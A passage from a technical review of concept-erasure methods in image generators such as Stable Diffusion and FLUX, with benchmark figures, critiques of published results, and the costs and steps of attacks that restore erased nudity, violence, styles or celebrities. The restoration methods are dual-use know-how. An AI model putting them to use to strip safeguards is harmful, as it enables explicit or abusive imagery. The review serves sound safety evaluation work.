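Receler's advantage was clearest with paraphrased prompts, such as one that describes a stealth bomber without using the word "airplane". A detector found the erased object in 18% of the resulting pictures, compared with 40% for ESD and 42% for UCE. The 18% is an average, and Receler did much worse on cars, which still appeared in 62% of the pictures from the model with cars erased. On one set of adversarial prompts for nudity, Receler failed 1% of the time and UCE about half the time, but Receler failed 31% of the time on another set.

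The same design is a problem in a model that anyone can download, because the file still contains the complete original model alongside the erasers. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) leaves methods with detachable modules out of its comparison because removing the modules trivially undoes the erasure. Receler may resist clever prompts much better than the 2022 safety checker, but it is just as easy to remove because it is also a separate part.

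Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, instead changed the text encoder. Their method, AdvUnlearn, searches for a short addition to the prompt that brings the concept back, applies the ESD target to the altered prompt, and repeats both steps 1,000 times.

Their first attempt, which trained the U-Net, cut the success rate of an attack with adversarial nudity prompts from 73% for plain ESD to 43%, but worsened the FID from 18.18 to 26.48. Next they added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on 243 prompts about everyday objects. Picture quality mostly recovered, but the attack success rate rose back to 65%. Both measures came out well only when they trained the text encoder instead of the U-Net, which gave an attack success rate of 21% and an FID of 19.34. The pictures still matched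 their prompts less closely than the original model's did, with a CLIP score of 0.290 against 0.311.

| Concept and model | Success rate of adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 73% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 21% |
| Van Gogh's style, UCE | 96% |
| Van Gogh's style, ESD | 36% |
| Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn | 2% |

These figures, all from Zhang and colleagues, apply to prompts made of ordinary text tokens. Another attack learns a new embedding from pictures of the concept and feeds it to the model in place of a word. Even against AdvUnlearn, it succeeded 39% of the time for nudity and 28% of the time for Van Gogh. Someone who has the model's files can supply such an embedding, but a hosted service usually accepts only text.

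AdvUnlearn's hardened text encoder also works in other models. It cut the attack success rate from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a more heavily modified model. This portability is also a weakness in an open model, because AdvUnlearn leaves the U-Net unchanged and anyone can download the ordinary CLIP encoder and put it back.

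### Erasure in FLUX and similar models

All these methods rely on features of early Stable Diffusion that FLUX lacks, such as separate cross-attention layers or noise prediction. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that these differences limit how well the older methods transfer, and introduced the first method designed for flow transformers.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), which tests a rival approach, describes EraseAnything as alternating between two kinds of training. The first erases the concept by applying the ESD target to the predicted direction, so that the concept's name pushes the picture away from the concept, and by penalising attention to the words that name it. The second preserves other concepts by training the model on unrelated ones and comparing its attention to the erased concept with its attention to others. Both change only a LoRA adapter on the parts of the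 network that process text, so the developer has to merge the adapter into the weights before release to prevent users from leaving it out.

*Z-Erase* (2026) covers transformers that process text and image as a single sequence throughout, whereas FLUX.1 does so only in its later blocks. In its tests on such models, UCE severely distorted the pictures, and EraseAnything sometimes failed to erase the concept or changed the rest of the picture. The paper's new method sets a limit on damage to other concepts and keeps strengthening the erasure during training as long as the damage stays within that limit, instead of fixing the balance between erasure and damage in advance.

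Few erasure methods are available for the newer models. *GEM* (2026) found only two made for FLUX to use in its comparison, one of them EraseAnything. Receler's code did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. ESD could be adapted, but it was less clear which layers to train. So most of the evidence on erasure still comes from models that are several years old.

### What the standard tests measure

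Most of the tests described so far measure whether the concept still appears under ordinary, paraphrased or adversarial prompts, and whether unrelated pictures have got worse. The results depend heavily on details of the measurement. UCE removed 49% of nudity detections in its developers' own test, but about 76% in the tests by Lu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, who used the same 4,703 prompts and the same detector, NudeNet. ESD-u removed 83% in its first paper and 64% in the UCE paper. NudeNet's total also includes feet and armpits, so the 111 detections that remained after MACE, down from 743, are not a count of pornographic pictures.

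Quality scores on COCO captions may hardly change when erasing one concept damages similar ones. A model with Barack Obama erased, for example, may have trouble with Will Smith but still draw dogs and kitchens well. Chatthee and colleagues therefore also compared pictures of 50 celebrities and 50 artistic styles before and after erasure, and kept these neighbouring concepts out of the training.

Their method, like UCE, changes the key and value matrices, but it limits how far each concept moves. A "push" changes the concept's output until it is sufficiently different from the original. A "pull" keeps the output close to that of a more general concept chosen by the developer, and how close it must stay depends on how similar the two were at the start. If "nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 to "professional" and "street performer" has 0.4, a rule that each must keep 80% sets the limits at 0.72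 and 0.32. A single limit for both would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method gave the best balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, styles and trademarked subjects such as Mickey Mouse. For nudity, it roughly matched DUO, an earlier method that is particularly strong in that category. The researchers also applied their method to FLUX.

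The tests reported here use prompts or, at most, a learned embedding, and leave the erased model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning can alter the weights that produce the erasure, while an adversarial prompt has to work around it. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that the erasure will hold in a hosted service, but weak evidence that it will hold in an open model.

### The developer's cost

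| Method | Weights that change | What the concept's name leads to |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, or all other U-Net layers | A picture steered away from the concept |
| UCE | Key and value matrices | A chosen replacement, or the result of an empty prompt |
| MACE | Key and value matrices | A more general or unrelated concept |
| Receler | Added modules only | A picture steered away from the concept |
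| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | A picture steered away from the concept |
| EraseAnything | Adapter on the parts that process text | A picture steered away from the concept |

Ordinary erasure takes little compute. UCE takes less than a minute, and MACE trains each adapter for 50 steps, or 120 for explicit content. MACE needs more training as the list of concepts grows, so erasing 100 celebrities takes 100 adapters and 5,000 steps in total. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls the method computationally demanding for that reason. *GEM* ran ESD on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 for 100 steps to erase a celebrity and 500 to erase nudity.

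Making erasure resistant to adversarial prompts takes much more computation. One round of AdvUnlearn takes 78.57 seconds on an RTX A6000, so 1,000 rounds take about 22 hours. Most of that time is spent searching for adversarial prompts. A faster version takes one search step per round instead of 30 and finishes in under three and a half hours, but the attack success rate for nudity rises from 21% to 29%. Lu and colleagues did not rerun another method, Selective Amnesia, because it needs four of these cards for more than 12 hours. That is still only about 50 hours of processor time, compared with the 150,000 hours it took to retrain Stable Diffusion on filtered data.

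## Experiments that restore an erased concept on purpose

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether concept erasure survives when someone fine-tunes the erased model to bring the concept back.

An attacker has good reason to prefer fine-tuning to adversarial prompts. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding a single adversarial prompt for FLUX can take more than 20 minutes. One reason is that FLUX uses a second text encoder, T5, whose output is nearly 18 times as large as CLIP's. Fine-tuning takes one run per concept, after which the model draws the concept from ordinary prompts in the usual half a minute per picture.

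Some experiments train the erased model on pictures of the concept. Others use the original model as a teacher, although anyone who has the original model can already generate the concept.

### Objects

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, deliberately used simple methods. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including churches, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish), using ESD for one set of models and UCE for another. They then fine-tuned these models in two ways and used an image classifier to measure how often the erased object appeared.

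The first way is ESD in reverse, which trains the model towards, rather than away from, the change that the concept's name makes to a prediction. This takes about 200 steps and needs no pictures. The second way is ordinary DreamBooth, which takes 500 steps and needs a small set of pictures of the object.

The classifier recognised the object in 74.88% of the original model's pictures and in 0.48% after ESD. The reversed objective raised the rate to 76.68%, slightly above the original, and DreamBooth raised it to 46.98%. After UCE, the rate was 11.24%, which the reversed objective raised to 48.80% and DreamBooth to 58.25%. The paper's text gives 59.03% for the reversed objective on UCE, but the ten results in its table average 48.80%.

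The results varied widely between objects. After UCE, the reversed objective restored French horns to 99.25% but tench to only 4.5%. UCE had hardly erased golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5% of the pictures, but after DreamBooth they appeared in only 15%. The drop could have occurred because DreamBooth uses a made-up word instead of the object's usual name, or because it has side effects on related prompts. A low score after DreamBooth is therefore weak evidence that the erasure held, and a high score may mean that the model has learned the object under a new name.

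In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to restore several concepts in a single run. This is harder than restoring one, because a change to the weights that helps one concept can set back another. When they simply trained an erased model on three objects together, a classifier recognised parachutes in 69.4% of the pictures, tench in 13.2% and English springer spaniels in 9.6%. Their method, LURE, adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions for different concepts from resembling each other.

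With three pictures per object and 1,000 steps, LURE restored four objects at once: English springers, French horns, golf balls and parachutes. Where UCE had erased them, LURE raised the average recognition rate from almost zero to 97%, the same as for the original model. Where RECE had erased them, LURE raised it from zero to 86.5%. RECE edits the cross-attention layers repeatedly to remove what earlier edits missed. LURE also worked on people and cartoon characters. For four celebrities erased with UCE, it raised the average CLIP score from 20.48 to 29.95, compared with 30.24 for the original model.

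These scores count only pictures that passed a filter. Sun and colleagues trained a small separate network on real pictures of the concepts, and their program keeps a generated picture only if this network ranks the intended concept first. Without the filter, recognition in the three-object test fell from 69.6% to 36.2% for tench and from 95.8% to 78.2% for parachutes, but only from 92.0% to 89.6% for English springers. A person could get a similar benefit by generating extra pictures and discarding the failures, so the filter affects the score more than the cost of restoring a concept. Because the filter also needed training pictures, LURE used more than three pictures per concept in total.

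### Artistic styles

Liu and Zhang also erased the styles of five painters. They scored each picture by the similarity between its CLIP embedding and that of a short description of the style. ESD lowered the average similarity from 0.219 to 0.093, and the reversed objective returned it to 0.217. DreamBooth raised the average to 0.666, three times the original model's score, and the score for Caravaggio reached 0.971.

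Liu and Zhang interpret this as a recovery that surpasses the original model. More likely, the model overfitted and learned to reproduce its few training pictures instead of painting new subjects in the style. Even overfitting may not explain scores this high, since CLIP similarities between pictures and matching texts are normally low. A score of 0.971 looks more like the result of comparing two similar pictures.

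The table for UCE also contains errors. It lists averages of 0.245 for the original model and 0.115 for the erased one, but the five painters' scores average 0.211 and 0.100. The reversed objective's scores are more believable because most of them are close to the original model's.

A later experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restored Van Gogh's style with a LoRA adapter. Their paper, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, introduces an erasure method called CeFlune, which compares the activity of each linear layer with and without the concept's name in the prompt, then retrains only the layers that respond to the name. To erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, it changed six layers, about 1% of the model's parameters.

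Li and colleagues took six models from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style and trained a rank-4 adapter on each for 100 steps, leaving the models' own weights unchanged. The training set was 2,000 Van Gogh imitations generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each step used one picture, so each run used at most 100 of them.

The erasure rate is the share of pictures in which a classifier does not detect Van Gogh's style. CeFlune's rate fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to 0% after 100. ESD, UCE and two other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, although UCE had started at only 43.5%. AdvUnlearn's rate fell from 92% to 72.5%. The test counted the style as present whenever Van Gogh was among the classifier's ten best guesses, so a stricter test might have found that less of the style had returned.

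CeFlune's resistance to attacks that leave the weights alone did not carry over to fine-tuning. In a separate test of attacks that change the prompt or another input, it had done better than the eight other methods. The average success rate of five such attacks was 23.69% against CeFlune, 30.05% against AdvUnlearn and 52.67% against ESD.

AdvUnlearn probably resisted restoration because the adapters changed only the U-Net, so its altered text encoder still produced a distorted encoding of Van Gogh's name. An attacker could put the ordinary encoder back, so the 72.5% gives little idea of what restoration would cost.

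Li and colleagues see a possible benefit in easy restoration. If the reasons for erasing a concept change later, a developer could bring it back with a small adapter.

### Nudity and violence

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the widest comparison of erasure methods. It tests six, including ESD, MACE and EraseAnything, on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. Its restoration method, CSR, uses the original model to retrain the erased one. The original model generates 40 pictures of the concept, then makes two predictions for each noisy version of these pictures, one with the concept's name and one without. The erased model learns to reproduce an exaggerated form of the difference between the two predictions.

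The same procedure works for both kinds of generator, although Stable Diffusion predicts noise and FLUX predicts a direction. CSR needs no outside pictures and no knowledge of the erasure method.

For nudity, Tae and colleagues generated three pictures for each of 95 prompts and ran the NudeNet detector on them. Their strict measure counts only the detector's five categories of explicit nudity and ignores others such as armpits and feet. By this measure, the average attack success rate across the six erasure methods rose from 8.60% to 40.29% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.60% to 50.47% on FLUX.

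The original Stable Diffusion scored 52.28% on the same test, so CSR recovered about three quarters of the original rate. The original FLUX scored only 19.65%, and after CSR the FLUX models produced explicit nudity about two and a half times as often as before the erasure. The exaggeration in the training target probably caused this increase. When Tae and colleagues trained an ESD-erased FLUX model only to match the original's predictions, the rate was 10.88% instead of 38.25%.

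MACE resisted best on Stable Diffusion, at 20.00%, and worst on FLUX, at 58.25%. The FLUX result is not a fair test of MACE, because Tae and colleagues adapted only its first stage to FLUX and left out the adapter training that follows.

CSR also raised the average rate of violent pictures from 39.04% to 59.92% on Stable Diffusion and from 21.33% to 71.44% on FLUX. It had mixed success with styles on FLUX. A classifier placed Picasso among its top three guesses for 73.33% of the pictures meant to imitate him, but did the same for Van Gogh in only 22.00% of his. The classifier never ranked either painter first for pictures from the original FLUX, so FLUX itself or the classifier may be partly responsible for the weak results.

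The two generators needed different amounts of data to restore the erased concept. On an ESD-erased Stable Diffusion model, training on a single picture raised the strict nudity rate from about 1% to 21.40%. Ten pictures gave 35.79% and forty gave 32.98%, so the extra thirty did not help. On FLUX, ten pictures gave 11.58% and forty gave 38.25%. The pictures' content also mattered, as forty landscapes gave only 10.53% on Stable Diffusion and 2.81% on FLUX. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

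Jiang and colleagues had developed ReFLUX, a method for FLUX, a year earlier. They found that erasure methods work in FLUX mainly by reducing the model's attention to the concept's words. Simply increasing this attention produced badly distorted pictures, so ReFLUX trains an adapter that increases it within limits and also steers the model's predictions towards the concept. Training takes 200 steps, uses four to eight pictures and updates only 3.57 megabytes of parameters.

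In tests on 109 prompts, ReFLUX raised the attack success rate for nudity from 29.35% to 88.99% after EraseAnything had erased the concept. ConceptPrune, which removes the weights that respond most strongly to a concept, was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10.09% to 72.47%. Both final rates exceed the 44.04% of unmodified FLUX, which the same adapter training raised to 100%.

ReFLUX did much worse when Tae and colleagues tested it. The average rate across their six erased FLUX models was about 28%, even when they counted all of NudeNet's exposed-body categories, whereas no erased model scored below 72% in Jiang and colleagues' own tests. Both studies used the same detector and threshold, and the original FLUX scored similarly in each, so the difference probably comes from how the two groups built the erased models and ran ReFLUX. Researchers also tend to tune their own method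 more carefully than a competing one.

The gap was much smaller when people judged the pictures. Tae and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to rate how clearly a concept had returned, from 1 to 5, using examples without explicit nudity. CSR averaged 4.62 and ReFLUX 4.52. Still, the disagreement between the automated tests suggests that someone who repeats a published method may need several attempts to get the published result, or may never get it.

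### Effects on other pictures

To check whether restoring a concept made the model worse at everything else, Tae and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures from everyday captions before and after CSR. Restoring nudity to an ESD-erased Stable Diffusion model changed its FID (lower is better) from 16.02 to 15.97. Across twelve combinations of model, concept and erasure method, FID never rose by more than 1.2 points, and it fell in seven of them.

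The other methods also did little damage. When LURE restored four objects that UCE had erased, recognition rates for the six objects UCE had not erased mostly rose or fell by a few points. The rate for gas pumps fell the most, from 75.8% to 69.8%. Jiang and colleagues restored 50 celebrities in FLUX and tested 50 others as a control. A recognition model identified the restored celebrities in 92.4% of their pictures and the control group in 91.7%.

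### Time, hardware and money

The table lists the main experiments. The last two columns give the share of pictures in which a classifier or detector found the concept.

| Experiment | Pictures | Steps | Card | Time | Erased → restored | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed ESD, ten objects after ESD (Liu and Zhang) | none | about 200 | RTX 4090 | 369 seconds | 0.48% → 76.68% | 74.88% |
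| DreamBooth, ten objects after ESD (Liu and Zhang) | a small set | 500 | RTX 4090 | 245 seconds | 0.48% → 46.98% | 74.88% |
| LoRA, Van Gogh after CeFlune (Li and colleagues) | up to 100 of 2,000 | 100 | V100 | — | 1% → 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, Van Gogh after AdvUnlearn (Li and colleagues) | up to 100 of 2,000 | 100 | V100 | — | 8% → 27.5% | 100% |
| CSR, nudity in Stable Diffusion, six methods (Tae and colleagues) | 40 | 500 | A100 | 2.4 minutes | 8.60% → 40.29% | 52.28% |
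| CSR, nudity in FLUX, six methods (Tae and colleagues) | 40 | 200 | A100 | 5 minutes | 7.60% → 50.47% | 19.65% |
| ReFLUX, nudity after EraseAnything (Jiang and colleagues) | 4–8 | 200 | H20 | — | 29.35% → 88.99% | 44.04% |
| LURE, four objects after UCE (Sun and colleagues) | 3 per object | 1,000 | RTX 4090 | — | 0.05% → 96.95% | 96.65% |

The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the concepts, prompts and classifiers differ. Step counts also do not reliably indicate running time. Reversed ESD took longer for 200 steps than DreamBooth did for 500, probably because each reversed ESD step requires several predictions.

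Liu and Zhang measured times for only one object, the cassette player, and averaged three runs. The times are for a fixed number of steps, not until a restoration succeeded, because even the original model produced a recognisable cassette player in only 6.75% of its pictures. The same number of steps should take about as long for a church or a parachute.

Restoring one object took 369 seconds of processor time with the reversed objective and 245 seconds with DreamBooth. Batifol estimates that fine-tuning FLUX.2 [klein] costs roughly $0.50. If that covers the 30 to 40 minutes that such a run takes on an RTX 4090, the rental price is about $0.75 to $1.00 an hour. At that price, restoring one object would cost 8 to 10 cents with the reversed objective and 5 to 7 cents with DreamBooth. Even at $5 an hour, the two runs would cost 51 and 34 cents.

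CSR's runs were similarly short. Even at $5 an hour for the A100, the Stable Diffusion run would cost 20 cents and the FLUX run 42 cents, though the run times used for these estimates may not include generating the 40 pictures. LURE would cost more than DreamBooth because it uses twice as many steps and four pictures per step. If the time grew in proportion, a run would take a little over half an hour and cost about 50 cents. That run would restore several concepts at once.

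These sums exclude failed attempts and the time needed to download the model, set up the software and collect pictures. For most people, that work would probably cost more than the graphics card.

Hardware needs depend on the generator. An RTX 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, was enough for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while the FLUX experiments used data-centre cards with 80 and 96 gigabytes. CSR changes about 2.5 billion of FLUX's parameters, which would not fit on a gaming card without further memory savings. ReFLUX trains far fewer, and Hugging Face has trained ordinary FLUX adapters in about 9 gigabytes by compressing the frozen weights. ReFLUX might therefore run on a gaming card, but Jiang and colleagues report results only for the 96-gigabyte card.

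The skill required also varies. DreamBooth is a standard tool with ready-made training programs, and a person who has used one to teach a model what their dog looks like could use it on an erased model. CSR, ReFLUX and LURE are research methods with their own training objectives, and running them takes some programming experience, even with published code.

Restoring a concept can take more computing time than erasing it. Li and colleagues measured how long it took to erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on V100 cards. UCE took 1.4 seconds, CeFlune 36 minutes, ESD three and a half hours and AdvUnlearn 53 hours. A user who spends four minutes undoing UCE has used more computing time than the developer. A user can undo ESD's hours of work in a few minutes, although part of that difference comes from the user's faster card.

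### Reversibility and the cost to an attacker

CSR requires the original model, and someone who has it can generate the concept without restoring anything. If a developer erases a concept before release and never publishes the original, CSR cannot work. CSR would be useful mainly to someone who wants the erased model for another reason, such as later improvements that the original lacks. Its results are good evidence that erasure is reversible, but most attackers would not face its price of 20 to 42 cents. Whether the original model is still available matters more to them.

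The reversed ESD objective probably takes its training target from the original model too, although the formulas don't specify which model to use. In the earlier example, with an erasure strength of 1, the concept's name changes the original model's prediction by +0.04 but the erased model's by −0.04. Training the erased model towards its own difference would push it further from the concept, which would make a recovery to 76.68% hard to explain.

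The LoRA experiment used the original model only to make training pictures. An attacker could instead use photographs of real Van Gogh paintings or the output of another generator. Pictures from the original model may be easier to relearn because they match what the erased model already draws. With other pictures, 100 steps might not be enough.

DreamBooth and LURE most closely match the situation of an attacker who has only the erased model, because they learn from pictures of the concept and do not need the original model as a teacher. When the erased concept was an object, they recovered between about half and nearly all of the original performance, at an estimated cost of less than a dollar per run.

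The evidence for restoring nudity is weaker in this setting. Sun and colleagues report that after UCE had erased nudity, LURE raised its CLIP score from 21.50 to 30.94, nearly the original model's 30.98. This score measures how well an image matches its description. They give no detection rate to compare with those for CSR and ReFLUX.

It is also uncertain whether these methods revive something the erased model still contains or teach it the concept again, though an attacker runs the same number of training steps either way. Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant. But Ruiz and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach Stable Diffusion entirely new subjects in about five minutes on an A100, so a 245-second DreamBooth run does not show that a concept was dormant. A proper comparison would train a model that had never learned the concept on the same pictures for the same number of steps.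 If that model learned more slowly, the difference would measure how much of the concept the erasure had left behind.

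## Experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning brings a concept back

The restoration experiments described so far used training pictures or a teacher model that contained the erased concept. Several groups have instead fine-tuned erased models on pictures without the concept, as a user might do just to teach the model a cartoon style or the look of a dog. The erased concept often came back anyway. A model cannot learn one actor's face from pictures of other actors, so this accidental return is better evidence that the concept was still in the model than its return after DreamBooth training on pictures of the concept itself.

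*From Dormant to Deleted* compares image classifiers that had unlearned some of their training pictures with one trained from scratch without those pictures. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50% of the unlearned pictures. Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures alone raised this to nearly 100%, while the classifier trained from scratch stayed at 50%. The same comparison for an image generator would be far more expensive, because it would mean training one from scratch.

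### Seven erasure methods and four kinds of concept

In the broadest test on image generators, *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues at MIT, 2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each erased model for 1,000 steps. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE and four others that retrain the model. SDD trains it to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. EraseDiff pursues a similar aim by solving two nested training problems. SalUn and SHS first look for the weights that matter most to the concept and then retrain those.

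The researchers erased four kinds of concept and chose pictures of the same general kind for the fine-tuning:

- They erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten others, including George Takei and Amy Winehouse. A celebrity detector judged the results.
- They erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on other fictional characters, such as Gandalf and Daffy Duck. Molmo, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, judged whether Iron Man appeared.
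- They erased cars, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on pictures of eight other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters, with five pictures of each. CLIP judged the results.
- They erased hate, harassment, violence and self-harm and fine-tuned with I2P prompts that had never produced a picture flagged as inappropriate. The classifier Q16 judged the results.

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the judge found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning.

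| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Cars, ships and birds | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | — |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
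| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

EraseDiff's result for objects is the most striking. It had erased cars, ships and birds almost completely, and fine-tuning on forty pictures of subjects such as trout and roses brought them back almost completely. The fine-tuning pictures for celebrities were closer to the erased concept because they also showed famous faces, though none showed any of the 100 erased people.

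A rise in the table does not always mean that fine-tuning brought a concept back. SalUn still drew the erased objects in 83.1% of pictures before any fine-tuning, so there was little left to bring back. UCE's score for unsafe content stayed steady for a similar reason. The researchers had picked prompts that produced an inappropriate picture at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 64.9% means that UCE had hardly erased this content. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer draw anything. The Iron Man figures are the least certain. MACE's rise from 10.0% to 26.7%, for example, has error margins of 10 and 16.7 points.

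The celebrity results for ESD, SDD and UCE followed the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD's rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, while UCE's went from 0.2% to 0.4%. Fine-tuning this version did not bring back Iron Man after ESD had erased the character.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that the more celebrities or objects ESD had erased at once, the more of them came back. They found no such effect for the other six methods.

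### How little fine-tuning it takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning on a smaller task, in which MACE had erased ten celebrities. After only 20 steps with all 250 training pictures, the detector recognised the erased celebrities in 12% of the generated pictures. After the full 1,000 steps with 50 training pictures, it recognised them in 16%. The 20 steps may not have covered all 250 pictures, which would require at least 13 pictures per step. The DreamBooth runs described earlier took 500 to 1,000 steps, so even a user who stops early has usually trained for well over 20 steps.

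Kim, Choi and colleagues at KAIST (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that erased content can return before the model has learned what the user wanted. They took models in which ESD or SDD had suppressed nudity and fine-tuned them on up to 848 Pokémon cartoons. They saved pictures every 200 steps and measured how often NudeNet flagged them and how closely they resembled the cartoons. The share of unsafe pictures rose steeply at first, and the cartoon style appeared only later. With a small training set, the safeguard weakened early and then stabilised, but with a large one the share of unsafe pictures kept growing and reached about 70% in some runs after SDD.

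Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards those of the original model, then towards the new style. In an experiment that supports this, they erased nudity with one adapter, trained a second on the cartoons, and then subtracted the second from the original model instead of adding it. The resulting model drew less nudity, even when prompted for it. Besides the cartoons, the second adapter had therefore learned something close to the opposite of the erasure.

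The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on how the concept had been erased and how the model was then fine-tuned. When ESD had changed the full model, 9.2% of test pictures were unsafe before fine-tuning. The share was 13.6% after full fine-tuning and 8.9% after training only an adapter. When both the erasure and the later fine-tuning used adapters, the share rose from 3.9% to 20.0%.

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in their benchmark for safety methods, *SPQR*, likewise found that adapters disturb most of the more robust methods less than full fine-tuning does, while methods that were weak to begin with failed either way. The benchmark covers what they call the "unintentional attacker", a user or company that weakens the safeguard by fine-tuning a safe model on harmless pictures without knowing which concepts the developer removed. They saw the same kind of failure in SDXL, Stable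 Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so it is not confined to the oldest models.

The benchmark's robustness score is better for ranking methods than for judging how much of a concept has returned. The score is 1 / (1 + e^d), where d is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, measured on a scale of 0 to 100. A model whose harmfulness has not changed scores 0.5, and a rise of only five points lowers the score to less than 0.01. Rises of ten and fifty points both give scores of practically zero.

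Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 on the Pokémon cartoons. When prompts mentioned an artist's signature, the model added one to 3% of pictures before fine-tuning and to 25% after 2,000 steps, although the cartoons had no signatures. They infer that fine-tuning reactivated something that earlier training had suppressed. The evidence for this is weaker than for ESD because Black Forest Labs has not published how it trained FLUX.1, so nobody outside the company knows whether it tried to suppress signatures.

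### Ordering the pictures by distance

Concepts described as "unrelated" to an erased concept can still differ in how close they are to it. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned erased models on ten concepts in sequence, starting with those closest to the erased one. A language model proposed the ten, and the researchers ordered them by how similar their text embeddings were to that of the erased concept. For the golf ball, the sequence runs from golf clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf through tennis balls and baseball gloves to yoga mats and piano keyboards. For Van Gogh's style, it begins with expressive landscapes and Fauvism and ends with Cubism and Surrealism.

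The researchers generated 50 pictures for each concept with Stable Diffusion 3. They prompted that model to leave out golf balls and removed any picture in which a classifier still found one. They then fine-tuned the erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one set of pictures after another, with eight passes through each. The work ran on two A6000 workstation cards with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

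George and colleagues measured stability in two ways. The first is the revival point, the number of concepts the model is trained on in sequence before the erased one counts as restored. Restoration requires passing two tests on 100 pictures: the average CLIP score must come within 0.02 of the original model's, and a classifier trained for the purpose must find the concept in at least 30% of the pictures. For the second measure, they trained a fresh copy of the erased model on each of the ten concepts alone and counted the passes through the pictures until the CLIP score crossed its threshold, stopping at 91 if it never did. Training on each concept alone separates the effect of the piano keyboards, for example, from that of the golf clubs that came before them in the sequence.

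The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives the results for the full sequence. The percentages in the table are the classifier's detection rates before the first concept and after the tenth, and the number in brackets is the revival point.

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 (4) | 8 → 44 (5) | 24 → 73 (2) |
| SalUn | 0 → 46 (3) | 15 → 70 (1) | — |
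| MACE | 0 → 15 (none) | — | 16 → 70 (none) |
| UCE | 1 → 11 (none) | 31 → 53 (0) | — |
| Receler | 0 → 4 (none) | 0 → 13 (none) | 0 → 61 (none) |

The unqualified claim in the paper's abstract that unlearned concepts revive under fine-tuning holds for ESD and SalUn, but not for every method. With ESD, dogs also returned after fine-tuning on two concepts, Lionel Messi after three and Pikachu after eight. UCE kept golf balls, dogs and Pikachu below both thresholds throughout, and Receler never reached a revival point for any concept in the supplement. UCE's revival point was 0 for Van Gogh, Picasso and cartoon styles, which means that it had failed to erase them before any fine-tuning.

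The golf ball's return after ESD is also less surprising than it would be if unrelated pictures had caused it. The golf ball crossed the thresholds after the fourth concept, and all 200 pictures up to that point were about golf.

The double threshold understates how much nudity returned. MACE's detection rate rose from 16% to 70% and Receler's from zero to 61%, but neither counts as a revival because their CLIP scores stayed too low. A picture can match its prompt poorly and still show a naked person, so the detection rate matters more for this kind of content. By that measure, neither method kept nudity erased. Most of the increase came within the first four of the ten concepts, after which MACE had reached 68% and Receler 53%.

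Revival points also vary between laboratories. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) repeated the sequence in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and the golf ball erased with ESD returned after the first 50 pictures instead of 200. In their version, UCE had not erased the golf ball, which appeared in 80% of generated pictures before any fine-tuning. They attributed this to UCE's settings and the format of the text embeddings. A single published revival point is therefore only a rough guide to how long an erasure will last.

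### Erased objects in answer to other prompts

All these tests use prompts that name the erased concept. A user with no interest in the concept would never type its name and might never notice that it had returned. But Suriyakumar and colleagues also found cases in which the concept appeared when the prompt didn't name it. After they erased cars from a model with MACE and fine-tuned it on other things, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" produced a car.

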